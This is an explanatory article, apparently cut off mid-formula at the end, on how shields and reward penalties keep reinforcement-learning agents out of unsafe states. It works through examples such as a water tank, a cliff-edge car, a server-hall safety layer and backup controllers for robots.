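# Shielding and reward shaping in safe deep reinforcement learning: how each works and where each fails

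## Learning a task without entering unsafe states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program (the agent, or learner) acts in an environment, receives a numerical score (the reward), and adjusts its choices to collect more reward over time. Researchers have applied it to board games, robots, driving and finance. A robot arm that learns by trial and error can hit somebody, however, so the subfield of safe reinforcement learning studies how to learn a task while staying out of situations that the designer has ruled out.

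Two methods from that subfield are shielding and reward design. A shield is a component outside the learner that blocks or changes unsafe actions before they take effect. Reward design gives unsafe behaviour a low reward, so that the agent learns to avoid it.

### States, rewards and values

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. An action is something the agent can do in that state, and a policy is a rule that maps each state to an action. Each action leads to a new state, often with some randomness, until the episode ends because the car has parked, crashed or run out of time.

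The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the start, r₁ the reward after one step, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so discounting favours quick routes. Murphy also makes γ look less arbitrary by interpreting 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step. Under this interpretation, γ = 0.95 suits an agent with about twenty steps left.

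The value V(s) is a policy's expected (average) return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Because these are averages over random outcomes, a policy with a high value can still end badly in some episodes. An agent with the Q-values of the best policy could act optimally just by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

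It has to estimate them instead. Q-learning, one of the simplest algorithms for this, keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action and corrects it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket compares the old estimate with a new one, which is the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the new state s′. The learning rate α, often about 0.1, sets how far the estimate moves. Two features of this rule matter for safety. First, a bad outcome lowers the estimate for the last action before it, and the correction spreads to earlier actions only on later visits. Second, the rule updates an action's estimate only when the agent takes that action, so the agent must sometimes explore by trying actions that look inferior. In the experiments in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt,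 Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), the agent acted at random on 5% of steps.

A table of estimates was enough for those experiments, whose environments have between 202 and 2,000 states. A table is impractical for camera images, since even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, includes continuous quantities and high-dimensional observations such as images among the reasons for the move to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table. The network takes the state as input and outputs either value estimates or an action. Each correction to the network changes its output for many states at once, and the network generalises to states it was not trained on.

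Deep networks can generalize to states they didn't see in training, which makes hard tasks feasible. But this also makes an agent's record of avoiding unsafe states weaker evidence that it will keep avoiding them, because the network produces an output for an unfamiliar state whether or not the output is any good. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that trained agents struggle with states outside their training experience.

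### Unsafe states and unsafe actions

An unsafe state is one that the designer has declared off limits, such as a collision, and a violation is an entry into one. The mistake that leads to a violation happens before the unsafe state is reached. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h towards a curb. Many actions keep the car safe when it is a kilometre away, but at one metre even the hardest braking will not stop it in time.

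Suppose the car is travelling at 80 km/h and can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 31 metres to stop. If it brakes 50 metres before the cliff, it stops with 19 metres to spare. If it holds its speed for one more second, it is 28 metres from the edge and will go over at about 25 km/h even under full braking. Neither the state at 50 metres nor the state at 28 metres is unsafe in itself. Holding speed at 50 metres was the unsafe action, because afterwards the agent could no longer rule out a violation, whatever it did next. When outcomes are random and safety can't be guaranteed, designers usually count an action as unsafe if it raises the probability of a violation above a set threshold.

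The safe set is the set of states from which some choice of actions avoids unsafe states forever. It includes the car at 50 metres but not the car at 28 metres. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calls a state like the second "irrecoverable", meaning that it is not itself a violation but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) calls such states "dead-ends".

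The designer chooses which states are unsafe, and the dynamics of the environment then determine which other states are irrecoverable, as *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out. On ice, the same car might brake at only 2 m/s² and need 123 metres to stop, so it is already in an irrecoverable state at 50 metres. A designer who knows exactly which outcomes to forbid may therefore still not know which actions to forbid.

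### A ledge and a detour

An invented example shows how reward and safety can conflict. An agent stands at a fork and must reach a goal that gives a reward of 10. One route follows a ledge, takes 4 steps and has a 0.05 chance of a fall. The other is a detour that takes 8 steps and has a 0.01 chance of a fall. Each probability is for the whole route, and the agent either reaches the goal or falls at the end of it. A fall ends the episode with no reward. The agent may also stand still, for a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.95.

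| Choice | Steps | Chance of a fall | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 4 | 0.05 | 0.95 × 0.95⁴ × 10 = 7.74 |
| Detour | 8 | 0.01 | 0.99 × 0.95⁸ × 10 = 6.57 |
| Standing still | – | 0 | 0 |

(In the ledge's row the first 0.95 is the chance of arriving and the second is the discount factor. That they coincide is an accident of the numbers.)

Under this reward, the best policy takes the ledge and falls once in twenty trips. An agent that does this has learned its task perfectly. When it falls, it loses only the 10 it would have earned on arrival, because the reward does not account for damage to the robot. The ledge would remain the better choice until the chance of a fall reached about 19%.

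The agent prefers the ledge because of discounting. The detour's four extra steps reduce the value of the goal by 18.5%, while its better odds of arriving add back only about 4%. Without discounting, the detour would be worth more, 9.9 compared with 9.5, and it is still worth more for any γ above roughly 0.99. Whether this agent walks on the ledge therefore depends on the discount factor, which has no obvious connection to falling.

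*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in Communications of the ACM, describes this behavior in a simulated delivery drone that has to fly past buildings in gusty wind. The agent trained without a shield settled on the shortest and narrowest path, with a relatively high risk of hitting a wall, even though its reward included a penalty for crashes.

### Three demands

Someone who asks for a safe agent may want no violations during training or none afterwards, and presumably also wants the task done. Brorholt and colleagues list these as three separate sub-goals: a final policy whose risk stays within a set threshold, a high expected reward, and few violations during training. An agent can easily meet one and miss another. If it stands still at the fork, it avoids falling but doesn't complete the task. If it tries each route 500 times before settling on the detour, it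 will fall about 30 times on average during those trials, including 25 times from the ledge, however careful it is afterwards.

Experiments show the same separation. In another drone test in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a second drone actively tried to collide with the agent's own. The agent without a shield eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded one, but the shielded agent reached that level in a fraction of the time and without a single violation. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, describes an unshielded agent that never learned to stay safe. It earned 1 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for slipping into lava, and it kept slipping into the lava throughout training even though it reached a reasonable reward, so the reward alone would not have revealed the problem.

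Avoiding violations during training matters more on a physical robot than in a simulator, because a violation may destroy the robot, while a simulator only has to be restarted. This is why work such as *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) treats zero violations in training as a goal in its own right.

The demands can also conflict. Brorholt and colleagues argue that reducing violations in training requires more cautious exploration, which may keep the agent from ever finding a faster or even safer route. This seems right for an agent that does not know its environment, but it does not always hold. In the windy drone test, agents whose shields allowed a 3% or 5% risk of a crash learned faster and earned more reward than the agent without a shield, apparently because the shields kept them from wasting time on hopeless paths. With the shield that allowed no risk, the agent took the long way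 round the building and earned a lower final reward.

### Two places to put safety

By default, an agent at the fork picks the action with the highest Q-value from the full list of actions. A designer can influence that choice by changing the list or the Q-values.

A shield lets through only the actions that a safety model, a description of how the environment responds, marks as safe. In masking, the agent sees only the safe actions and chooses among them. In replacement, it can propose any action, and the shield substitutes a safe one if the proposal is unsafe. If a shield blocks the ledge, the best remaining choice is the detour, which has 1.17 less expected return and a fifth of the risk. This protection holds from the first step of training. But the shield doesn't change the actions' values, so if it is removed after training, the ledge becomes available again and is still the better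 route by the task reward.

Reward design changes the values and leaves the list as it is. If the deduction for falling is large enough, the agent learns to value the ledge below the detour and avoids it even without a shield. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the main advantage of such methods is that they need no explicit model of the environment, since the agent learns about danger from experience. But the agent has to fall, probably many times, before the deduction affects its estimates, and its random exploratory moves can still take it onto the ledge. The same researchers add that a hand-written reward may overlook some detail, so that the agent learns to score well by unsafe means, and that even a correct reward does not guarantee a safe policy.

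Many texts, including the thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), use "reward shaping" for any penalty on unsafe actions. In the strict sense, the term covers only additions to the task reward that speed up learning and leave the best policy unchanged. A safety penalty, by contrast, is meant to change the best policy when that policy would enter unsafe states.

Constrained reinforcement learning, a third approach, measures unsafe behavior as a cost separate from the reward and looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays below a limit. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how Lagrangian methods turn this limit into a penalty in the reward. *ProSh* (2025) notes that these methods do not formally guarantee safety, either during training or for the trained policy.

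Brorholt and colleagues tested a larger version of the choice between the ledge and the detour. In their "crossroads" environment, the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state at each step. An agent without a shield, trained with a penalty for violations, ended up on the higher-reward road. Its average reward was 9.57, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. With a shield, the agent earned 5.12, and 0.0% of its episodes were unsafe.

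In a second environment, where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the unshielded agent's final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, again despite a penalty that the paper describes as strong. The paper attributes this to frequent positive rewards outweighing the occasional negative ones, as in the ledge example. The experiments used only one penalty for each environment, so they don't show what a larger one would have done.

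## How a shield works out which actions are safe

A shield has to determine whether an action is safe before the agent takes it, sometimes many steps before anything could go wrong. Researchers introduced shields in 2015 as add-ons for reactive systems, which are programs and circuits that respond continuously to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to learning agents. Before training begins, its method uses a safety rule and a rough model of the environment to work out which actions to allow in each state.

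Their worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the inflow valve is open and none if it is closed, and 0 to 1 litre flows out either way. The agent sets the valve once a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after every switch the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. A heater keeps the water warm, and the agent's task is to save energy. The heater's consumption depends on the water level, and the agent has to discover how.

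### Writing the rule down

Alshiekh and colleagues write the safety rule in linear temporal logic, a notation that adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The tank's rule has four parts, which must all hold:

G (level > 0)

G (level < 100)

G ((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

G ((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The third line limits wear on the valve. If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. The fourth line is the same rule for opening.

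A list of forbidden water levels could not express these last two lines, because they concern the order of events. Closing the valve at 50 litres may be fine or may break the rule, depending on when the valve last moved. Standard algorithms therefore translate the formula into an automaton, a simple machine whose state records the part of the past needed to check the rule. For the tank it has six states: the valve is open or closed, and has been so for one second, two seconds, or three or more. With this timer included in the state, breaking the rule means entering an unsafe state, just as it does for a forbidden water level.

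The method handles rules whose violation always shows up after finitely many steps and cannot be repaired later, such as "every request gets an answer within five steps." It does not handle a rule like "the drone eventually reaches its destination," because a drone still in the air might yet arrive. Logicians call this kind of rule a liveness property. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a shield can support such a goal by blocking actions that would make it impossible, such as draining the battery too early. Whether the drone then arrives depends on the agent, for example whether it keeps exploring until it has tried every action the shield allows.

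### A model of what matters for safety

The safety model only has to describe the parts of the environment that the rule mentions. For the tank, it tracks the water level in one-litre bands and how much the level can change in a second. The level can rise by 0 to 2 litres with the valve open and fall by 0 to 1 litre with it closed. The model leaves out the heater and its energy use, although the agent's reward depends only on these.

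This makes shields practical for deep reinforcement learning, where the full state may be an image. When Alshiekh and colleagues shielded an agent in the submarine game Seaquest, the agent's neural network received the raw screen, while the shield used only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board. The tank's shield took less than a second to compute.

The model may be crude, but it must include everything the real environment can do. It may also include things that never happen. It contains no probabilities, so a rare event counts the same as a common one.

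### Removing states until nothing changes

Next, the method combines the rule with the model. Each combined state pairs one of 100 water-level bands with one of 6 valve-timer states, which gives 600 combinations. Adding one state for a broken rule and another for behaviour that the model excludes gives the 602 states that Alshiekh and colleagues report.

The method sets up a two-player game on these states. The agent picks the valve setting, and the environment picks how the level changes within the model's limits. The method treats the environment as an opponent because the guarantee has to hold for every behaviour that the model permits.

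To find the safe set (the "winning region" in the language of games), an algorithm starts with all the states that are not unsafe and shrinks this set in rounds:

W₀ = all states that are not unsafe

Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ where at least one action leads only to states in Wₖ

Each round keeps a state if some action leads to a state that hasn't been removed, whatever the environment does. There are finitely many states, so eventually a round removes none, and the remaining states form the safe set W. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that the computation takes time proportional to the size of the game. The shield then allows an action in a state if every possible next state lies in W.

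The tank's automaton tracks the level in whole bands and treats any level below 1 litre or above 99 litres as a violation.

In the first round, the algorithm checks states where the valve has been open for two seconds and must stay open for one more. The level can rise by 2 litres in that time, so the algorithm removes every such state with a level above 97 litres. In the second round, it checks states where the valve has been open for one second and must stay open for two more. If the level is above 95 litres, the next second could lead to one of the states already removed, so it removes these states too.

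In the third round, the algorithm reaches states where the valve has been closed long enough that the agent may open it. Opening it commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which can add 3 × 2 = 6 litres. From 93 litres the level can reach 99, which is within the limit, but from anything higher it could go over. Leaving the valve closed is still safe above 93 litres, so the algorithm keeps those states, and the shield only has to block opening the valve in them.

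The lower limit works the same way. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, in which the tank can lose 3 litres. To end with at least 1 litre, the tank must hold at least 4 when the agent closes the valve. A valve that has already been closed for three seconds can stay closed a little longer, since the tank loses at most 1 litre each further second. Once the level is below 2 litres, the shield has to open the valve and keep it open until the level is back at 4. The level cannot fall while the valve is open, because at least 1 litre a second comes in and at most 1 goes out.

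Alshiekh and colleagues give the thresholds of 93 and 4 litres. The other limits in the table follow from the same arithmetic.

| Valve | Water level (litres) | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | below 2 | opening only |
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | 2 to 93 | either setting |
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | above 93 | staying closed only |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | below 4 | staying open only |
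| Open for 3 seconds or more | 4 to 97 | either setting |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | above 97 | closing only |
| Switched less than 3 seconds ago | any in the safe set | keeping the setting |

So over most of the tank's range, the agent can choose freely once the three seconds are up and look for the level that uses the least energy.

The same method is much less useful at the fork from the previous section. Both the ledge and the detour can end in a fall, and the environment player can choose that outcome, so the shield blocks both routes. The agent then stands still for a return of 0. If it could not stand still, no action at the fork would be safe, and the method could not produce a shield. To block the ledge and allow the detour, a shield has to account for how likely a fall is.

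### Two guarantees and the assumption behind them

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct and that they interfere as little as possible.

A shield is correct if the agent never breaks the rule and always has at least one action left. Suppose the agent starts in the safe set. At least one action keeps every possible next state inside the set, because otherwise the algorithm would have removed the current state. The shield allows only such actions, so the agent is still in the safe set after its next move, and the same argument applies to every later move. Since the safe set contains no unsafe states, the agent never enters one.

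This proof does not depend on how the agent learns or how well it performs, so it covers both an untrained network that acts at random and a trained one in a state it has never encountered.

Minimum interference means that the shield blocks an action only when it has to. If the shield blocks an action, the environment player can force a violation within finitely many steps of that action. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the block is necessary by constructing a second environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, and in which every sequence of events that the model permits has some chance of happening. In that environment, the blocked action could lead to a violation whatever the agent does afterwards. As far as the model and observations show, the agent could be in this environment, so a shield that allowed the action could not guarantee safety.

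The shield therefore interferes as little as possible for a given model, and a cruder model leads to more blocking. If the tank's inflow never actually exceeded 1 litre a second, opening the valve would be safe up to 96 litres, but a shield built on the original model would still block it above 93. The one-litre bands also lead to more blocking, since with exact levels the agent could safely open the valve anywhere below 94 litres and close it anywhere above 3.

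Both proofs assume that the real environment behaves only in ways the model allows. If the inflow could reach 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres might bring the level to 102. Any behaviour outside the model moves the game to the extra state set aside for it, which Alshiekh and colleagues call a "paradise state" because the agent wins from there whatever happens. In practice, the shield's guarantee no longer holds after such behaviour.

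How much this matters depends on how good the available models are. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics as a requirement "seldom met in practice". Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable because without a model there is no way to know which actions are unsafe in which state. That seems right if the agent must never make a mistake, even during training. The model also has to receive correct inputs. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield can keep a vehicle out of every state marked as a collision, but cannot ensure that the vision system has recognised the obstacle.

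### Masking and replacement

Once a shield has identified the safe actions, it can restrict the agent to them by masking, which lets the agent choose only from those actions, or by replacement, which swaps any unsafe action the agent chooses for a safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues call masking "preemptive" shielding and replacement "post-posed" shielding.

Masking lets the agent choose among the safe actions, which is useful because the agent, unlike the shield, learns from rewards. But masking needs a learning algorithm that can take a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. Versions of some popular deep algorithms can do this, including deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimisation (a method that adjusts the policy directly, in small steps). Masking can be hard to add to other algorithms.

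Replacement works with any algorithm and with a policy that has finished learning, and the agent doesn't need to know about the shield. The difficulty is choosing the substitute. In the original construction, it can be any safe action, as long as it is always the same in the same situation. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* lists better options, such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action with the highest Q-value. A poor substitute can slow exploration. Replacement also blurs the link between an action and its reward, because the environment responds to a different action from the one the agent proposed. Designers have to decide what reward the blocked action should receive.

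Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranking of actions, which reduces the problem of the substitute. The shield executes the first safe action on the list and chooses one itself only if the whole list is unsafe. Suppose a shield at the fork blocks only the ledge, and its fixed substitute is to stand still. An agent that proposes only the ledge, for an expected return of 7.74, stands still and receives no reward. If it submits the ranking "ledge, detour, stand still", it takes the detour, which has an expected return of 6.57. For an agent that always chooses the action with the highest Q-value, replacement with a ranking of every action gives the same result as masking.

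A ranking can also speed up learning, since the agent can update several estimates in one step. If the agent ranks three actions and all are unsafe, it can make four updates, one for each blocked action and one for the action the shield executed.

### Why the learner has to see the shield's state

A shield is of limited use if it keeps the agent from learning its task. For some algorithms, including Q-learning with a table, there are proofs that the agent's estimates eventually converge to the correct values under certain conditions. Alshiekh and colleagues show that these proofs still apply with a shield in place. The shield and the environment together behave like a new environment, so an algorithm that converges in any ordinary environment also converges in this one. It finds the best policy that the shield permits, which may earn less than the best policy without a shield.

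The proofs assume that the chances of each outcome depend only on the state the learner sees and the action it takes. A shield with a memory can break this assumption. Suppose the tank is at 50 litres with the valve open, and the learner sees the level and the valve setting but not the timer. If it proposes to close the valve ten seconds after opening it, the valve closes, but if it proposes this after one second, the shield keeps the valve open. The learner sees the same state and action lead to different results, and Q-learning would combine them into a single estimate that is wrong for both.

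The remedy is to add the shield's state, here the valve timer, to the learner's input. This can make the input much larger, because the shield's state combines the states of the rule's automaton and the safety model. But if the rule restricts each moment on its own, as "never touch a wall" does, and the latest observation determines the safety model's state, the shield needs no memory and the learner needs only its usual observations.

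Replacement also requires the shield to choose its substitute with fixed probabilities when none of the agent's proposals is safe, because otherwise the environment would seem to change during training. Neither condition is needed for safety. An agent that cannot see the shield's state may learn badly, but the shield still blocks its unsafe actions. Most deep learning algorithms have no general convergence proof to preserve, so for them the result is mainly useful for deciding what to include in the network's input.

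### Shields that change while the agent is running

The original method computes a shield once, for one fixed rule. This does not work for a robot in an unfamiliar building, because each obstacle it discovers adds to the places it must not enter. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) designed a shield for this case in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*.

The robot in Corsi and colleagues' study senses a square area around itself, divided into 20 × 20 = 400 cells at the coarsest resolution they tested. They prepare 400 simple shields in advance, each for an obstacle in a single cell. At run time they take the shields for the occupied cells and keep only the actions that all of them allow. This avoids preparing a shield for every possible combination of occupied cells, which would mean computing 2⁴⁰⁰ shields. It also avoids computing a new shield from scratch at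 every step, which causes delays that could be fatal.

This intersection can still contain dead ends. In a narrow spot, for example, the shield for one obstacle may allow only a left turn while the shield for another allows only a right turn. Each shield alone lets the robot drive in, but no action there satisfies both. The algorithm therefore runs the removal procedure again to remove these dead ends. This run has far fewer transitions to check because the simple shields have already excluded many. Corsi and colleagues prove that the result is just as permissive as a shield computed from scratch on the same grid.

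A newly discovered obstacle can also leave the new shield without any safe action at the robot's current position. To prevent this, the shield treats everything outside the visible square as an obstacle, so that the robot can always stay safe within the area it has already seen. If the new shield still has no safe action, the robot keeps using the old one until a later shield has one. The proof that this works assumes that the obstacles don't move.

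Preparing the simple shields took about 3 to 19 minutes, depending on the resolution. Each update at run time took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, and was up to five times faster than computing a new shield. A few seconds is far longer than the robot model's 0.1-second time step, so the prototype is probably too slow to steer a real robot at that rate. In some simulations the robot got stuck, which the safety rule permits.

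Other recent shields revise their assumptions about the environment. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes shields that allow more actions as the agent gathers knowledge. An expert writes a safety model with unknown quantities, which the system narrows down from measurements at run time. A theorem prover checks the safety argument. In the tank example, evidence that the inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres a second would raise the limit for opening the valve from 93 litres to 94.5. Because the evidence is statistical, the shield guarantees safety only with high probability.

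*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a way to update a shield when assumptions about the environment turn out to be false. The shield's rules are written in GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic in which the designer states assumptions about the environment separately from what the system must achieve, including liveness goals. When the environment violates an assumption, the method repairs the rules with a form of automated logical learning and computes a new shield from them.

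### Tools for building shields

Until recently, using a shield took considerable expertise. Tempest, a program that computes shields for environments with random outcomes, ran mainly from the command line, and researchers had to convert its output by hand before using it in training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* presents TempestPy, a Python library that connects Tempest to Gymnasium, the interface many reinforcement-learning programs use for their environments.

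The user gives TempestPy a safety model, a safety rule and the highest risk that the shield should accept. Before training, TempestPy computes and stores the risk of every action in every state. During training, a short function supplied by the user translates each observation into a state of the safety model. TempestPy then looks up the risks for that state and masks or replaces the unsafe actions. If no action is within the accepted risk, the masking version allows the least risky ones.

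Writing the safety model remains the hard part. For small grid worlds, the same paper offers a companion library called MiniGridSafe, which generates the model automatically from the environment. It includes slippery tiles, controls that sometimes repeat the last action, and other moving characters. The generated model treats these characters as opponents, as in the water-tank game, even if they only follow a fixed route. The shield is then safe against anything they could do, but it may block moves that are safe given the route they actually follow.

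For other environments, users have to write the model themselves. TempestPy can only handle small models because it lists every state individually. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the most advanced methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

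## Shields for continuous actions

The water tank's valve has two settings, so a shield can store which of them it allows in each state. But a motor force can take any value in a range. If a designer divides each rotor's force range on a four-rotor drone into 2,000 steps, there are 1.6 × 10¹³ combinations to check in each state, and the drone's states also vary continuously. Shields for such systems therefore replace the stored list with a calculation that runs each time the agent proposes an action.

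A shield can check each proposed action with a yes-or-no test. Krasowski and colleagues define a safety function that returns 1 if it can verify that the action is safe in the current state and 0 otherwise. It must never accept an unsafe action, though it may reject a safe one. After a rejection, the shield executes either a random verified action or the output of a fail-safe controller. Only the fail-safe controller is practical when there is no time to compute the whole set of safe actions.

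Projection instead executes the safe action closest to the proposed one. If the agent proposes slightly too much force, projection reduces it slightly, whereas a fail-safe controller might stop the vehicle. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, so it suits forces and velocities better than many discrete actions. The designer can also mask continuous actions by rescaling the agent's output to the safe interval, such as −2 to 1 newton, but the shield must then determine the whole interval before the agent chooses an action.

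### The smallest correction that respects a limit

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) presents an early form of projection called a safety layer. It is meant for physical systems in which a measured quantity, such as the temperature in a data centre, must stay below a limit. This quantity is called the safety signal. The designer needs logs of states, actions and the states that followed, but no physical model.

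Let c be the current value of the signal, C its limit, and a the action, written as a list of numbers with one for each control. The layer predicts the next value of the signal as

c′ = c + g · a

Here g · a is the sum of the controls, each multiplied by its own coefficient. A small neural network computes the coefficients g from the state, so a control's effect can differ between states. Within one state, the effect is proportional to the control's value.

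Dalal and colleagues trained this network on 1,000 episodes of random actions before the agent started learning. Ten hidden units were enough. Varied data mattered more than accurate predictions. When they repeated one random action throughout each episode, the network predicted the signal better but the safety layer worked less well.

Suppose the agent proposes the action u. The layer looks for the action a that

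minimises ½‖a − u‖² subject to c + g · a ≤ C

where ‖a − u‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two actions. If u already respects the limit, the answer is u. Otherwise the action has to change until the predicted signal equals C. A change at right angles to g would leave the predicted signal where it is, so the shortest route runs along g, and the answer has the form a = u − λg for some number λ. Putting this into c + g · a = C and solving for λ gives the whole method:

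λ = max(0, (c + g · u − C) / (g · g))

a = u − λg

The numerator is the predicted overshoot, and g · g is the amount by which the signal falls for each unit of λ.

In an invented example, a server hall is at 24 °C and its limit is 25 °C. The agent saves energy by turning down the fans and the pumps, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In the current state g = (3, 1), so turning the fans fully down would add 3 degrees by the next step and turning the pumps fully down would add 1. The agent proposes u = (0.8, 0.6). The predicted temperature is 24 + 2.4 + 0.6 = 27 °C, which is 2 degrees over the limit. Since g · g = 9 + 1 = 10, λ is 2/10 = 0.2, and the corrected action is (0.8 − 0.6, 0.6 − 0.2) = (0.2, 0.4). This gives 24 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 25 °C, exactly the limit. The fans change more than the pumps because they affect the temperature more.

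The correction takes a few multiplications and adds almost nothing to the computing time. Dalal and colleagues had first tried a general neural network that took the state and action together as input. It also produced safe corrections, but it needed a numerical search at every step, which was slow, hard to tune and could miss the closest safe action.

### Two cases that break the safety layer

The formula assumes that at most one limit forces a correction at a time. Suppose the plant also cools a second hall, again at 24 °C with a limit of 25 °C, where only the pumps affect the temperature and g = (0, 5). The proposed action would heat this hall to 27 °C, so its λ is 2/25 = 0.08. The layer applies only the correction with the largest λ, the one for the first hall. The resulting action, (0.2, 0.4), leaves the second hall at 26 °C, still above its limit.

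Dalal and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable for an agent avoiding obstacles, since usually one obstacle is closest. They report that corners caused no trouble in their simulations. For other systems, they suggest merging several signals into one or trying every combination of limits that might apply. A designer can also pass the problem to a solver for quadratic programs, which have a quadratic objective and linear limits.

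The other assumption is that a correction can take effect within one or a few steps. A lorry travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. If the shield acts every tenth of a second and has to keep the lorry at least 1 metre from a wall, it won't intervene until the lorry is about 3 metres away, even with a perfect one-step prediction, because the lorry travels only 2 metres per step. Full braking then reduces the distance travelled in the next step by 2.5 centimetres. The linear model also wrongly predicts that the signal won't change when every control is at zero, although a coasting lorry is still moving.

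Dalal and colleagues allow for inertia by having the safety layer act before the limit is reached. In one of their tasks, the layer starts to correct a ball's velocity when the ball is within 0.1 of the edge of an area 1 unit wide. No violations occurred in any of their runs with the layer. But a fixed margin works badly for the lorry, which needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s and 20 centimetres from walking pace. A margin that is safe at full speed would keep a slow lorry out of space it could use. Krasowski and colleagues class the safety layer among methods with probabilistic guarantees, which may occasionally miss an unsafe action.

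### Invariant sets and backup controllers

The lorry's margin must depend on its speed as well as its position, so its shield needs a safe set like the water tank's, which control engineers call a control invariant set. The tank had few enough states to check one by one. For continuous states, a designer can check points on a grid, but the number of points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, a vehicle described by three numbers needs a million points, and a drone described by ten needs 10²⁰.

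Many methods therefore verify only a small set of states and extend it with a backup controller. Near an equilibrium, such as a drone hovering in place, a simple linear controller can push the system back in proportion to how far it has drifted, and engineers can prove that this controller keeps the system inside a small region. A state outside this region also counts as verified if the backup controller can bring the system from there into the region without passing through an unsafe state. The shield allows an action only if it leads to a verified state. If the agent's next proposed action fails the check, the backup controller can carry out the return that the shield has already checked.

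A better backup controller gives the agent more freedom. At 50 metres from the cliff, the car from the first section could stop from 102 km/h with full braking at 8 m/s². If the backup controller brakes at only 4 m/s², the shield can verify speeds only up to 72 km/h. At 80 km/h the car could still stop in time with full braking, but the shield can't verify that the backup controller would stop it, so it has to slow the car down earlier.

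*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) describes a shield that checks, before each action, whether the backup controller could still return the system safely to the small verified set. The shield simulates the agent's proposed action for one step and then the backup controller for a fixed number of steps. The equations of motion are unknown, so the simulation uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that learns from recorded data and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Each predicted state is therefore a region instead of a point. The shield executes the proposed action if all the regions avoid the unsafe states and the last one lies inside the verified set. Otherwise it executes the backup controller's action.

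Each check has a small chance of being wrong, and these chances add up over an episode. For Hopper, a simulated hopping robot described by 11 numbers, Goodall allowed an error of 0.0001 per step over 1,000 steps, which guarantees a probability of at least 0.9 that an episode has no violations. The guarantee also assumes that the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are accurate. Early in training they were not, and some violations occurred.

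On Hopper, the robot stayed upright and collected the full survival bonus, but the shield intervened at every step, so the agent never controlled it. Goodall attributes such limits to the quality of the backup controller and the size of the verified set, and calls verifying large enough sets for complex robots an open problem.

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) enlarge the set by training the backup controller. A proven linear controller still runs inside the small region, and outside it a neural network steers the system back. The network's reward is βᴺ, for some β below 1, if it reaches the region safely in N steps, and zero if it enters an unsafe state first. With β = 0.99, the reward is 0.90 for reaching the region in 10 steps and 0.61 for reaching it in 50, so the network learns to get there quickly.

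No one has to prove that the backup network is safe, because the shield uses an exact model to simulate whether the network can bring the system back to safety from the current state. If the network cannot, that state is not in the verified set. A poor backup network therefore makes the set smaller but does not weaken the guarantee.

The second stage trains the agent on its task, with a projection that keeps the system inside the verified set. The projection uses a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. The executed action must satisfy

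rate of change of h ≥ −αh

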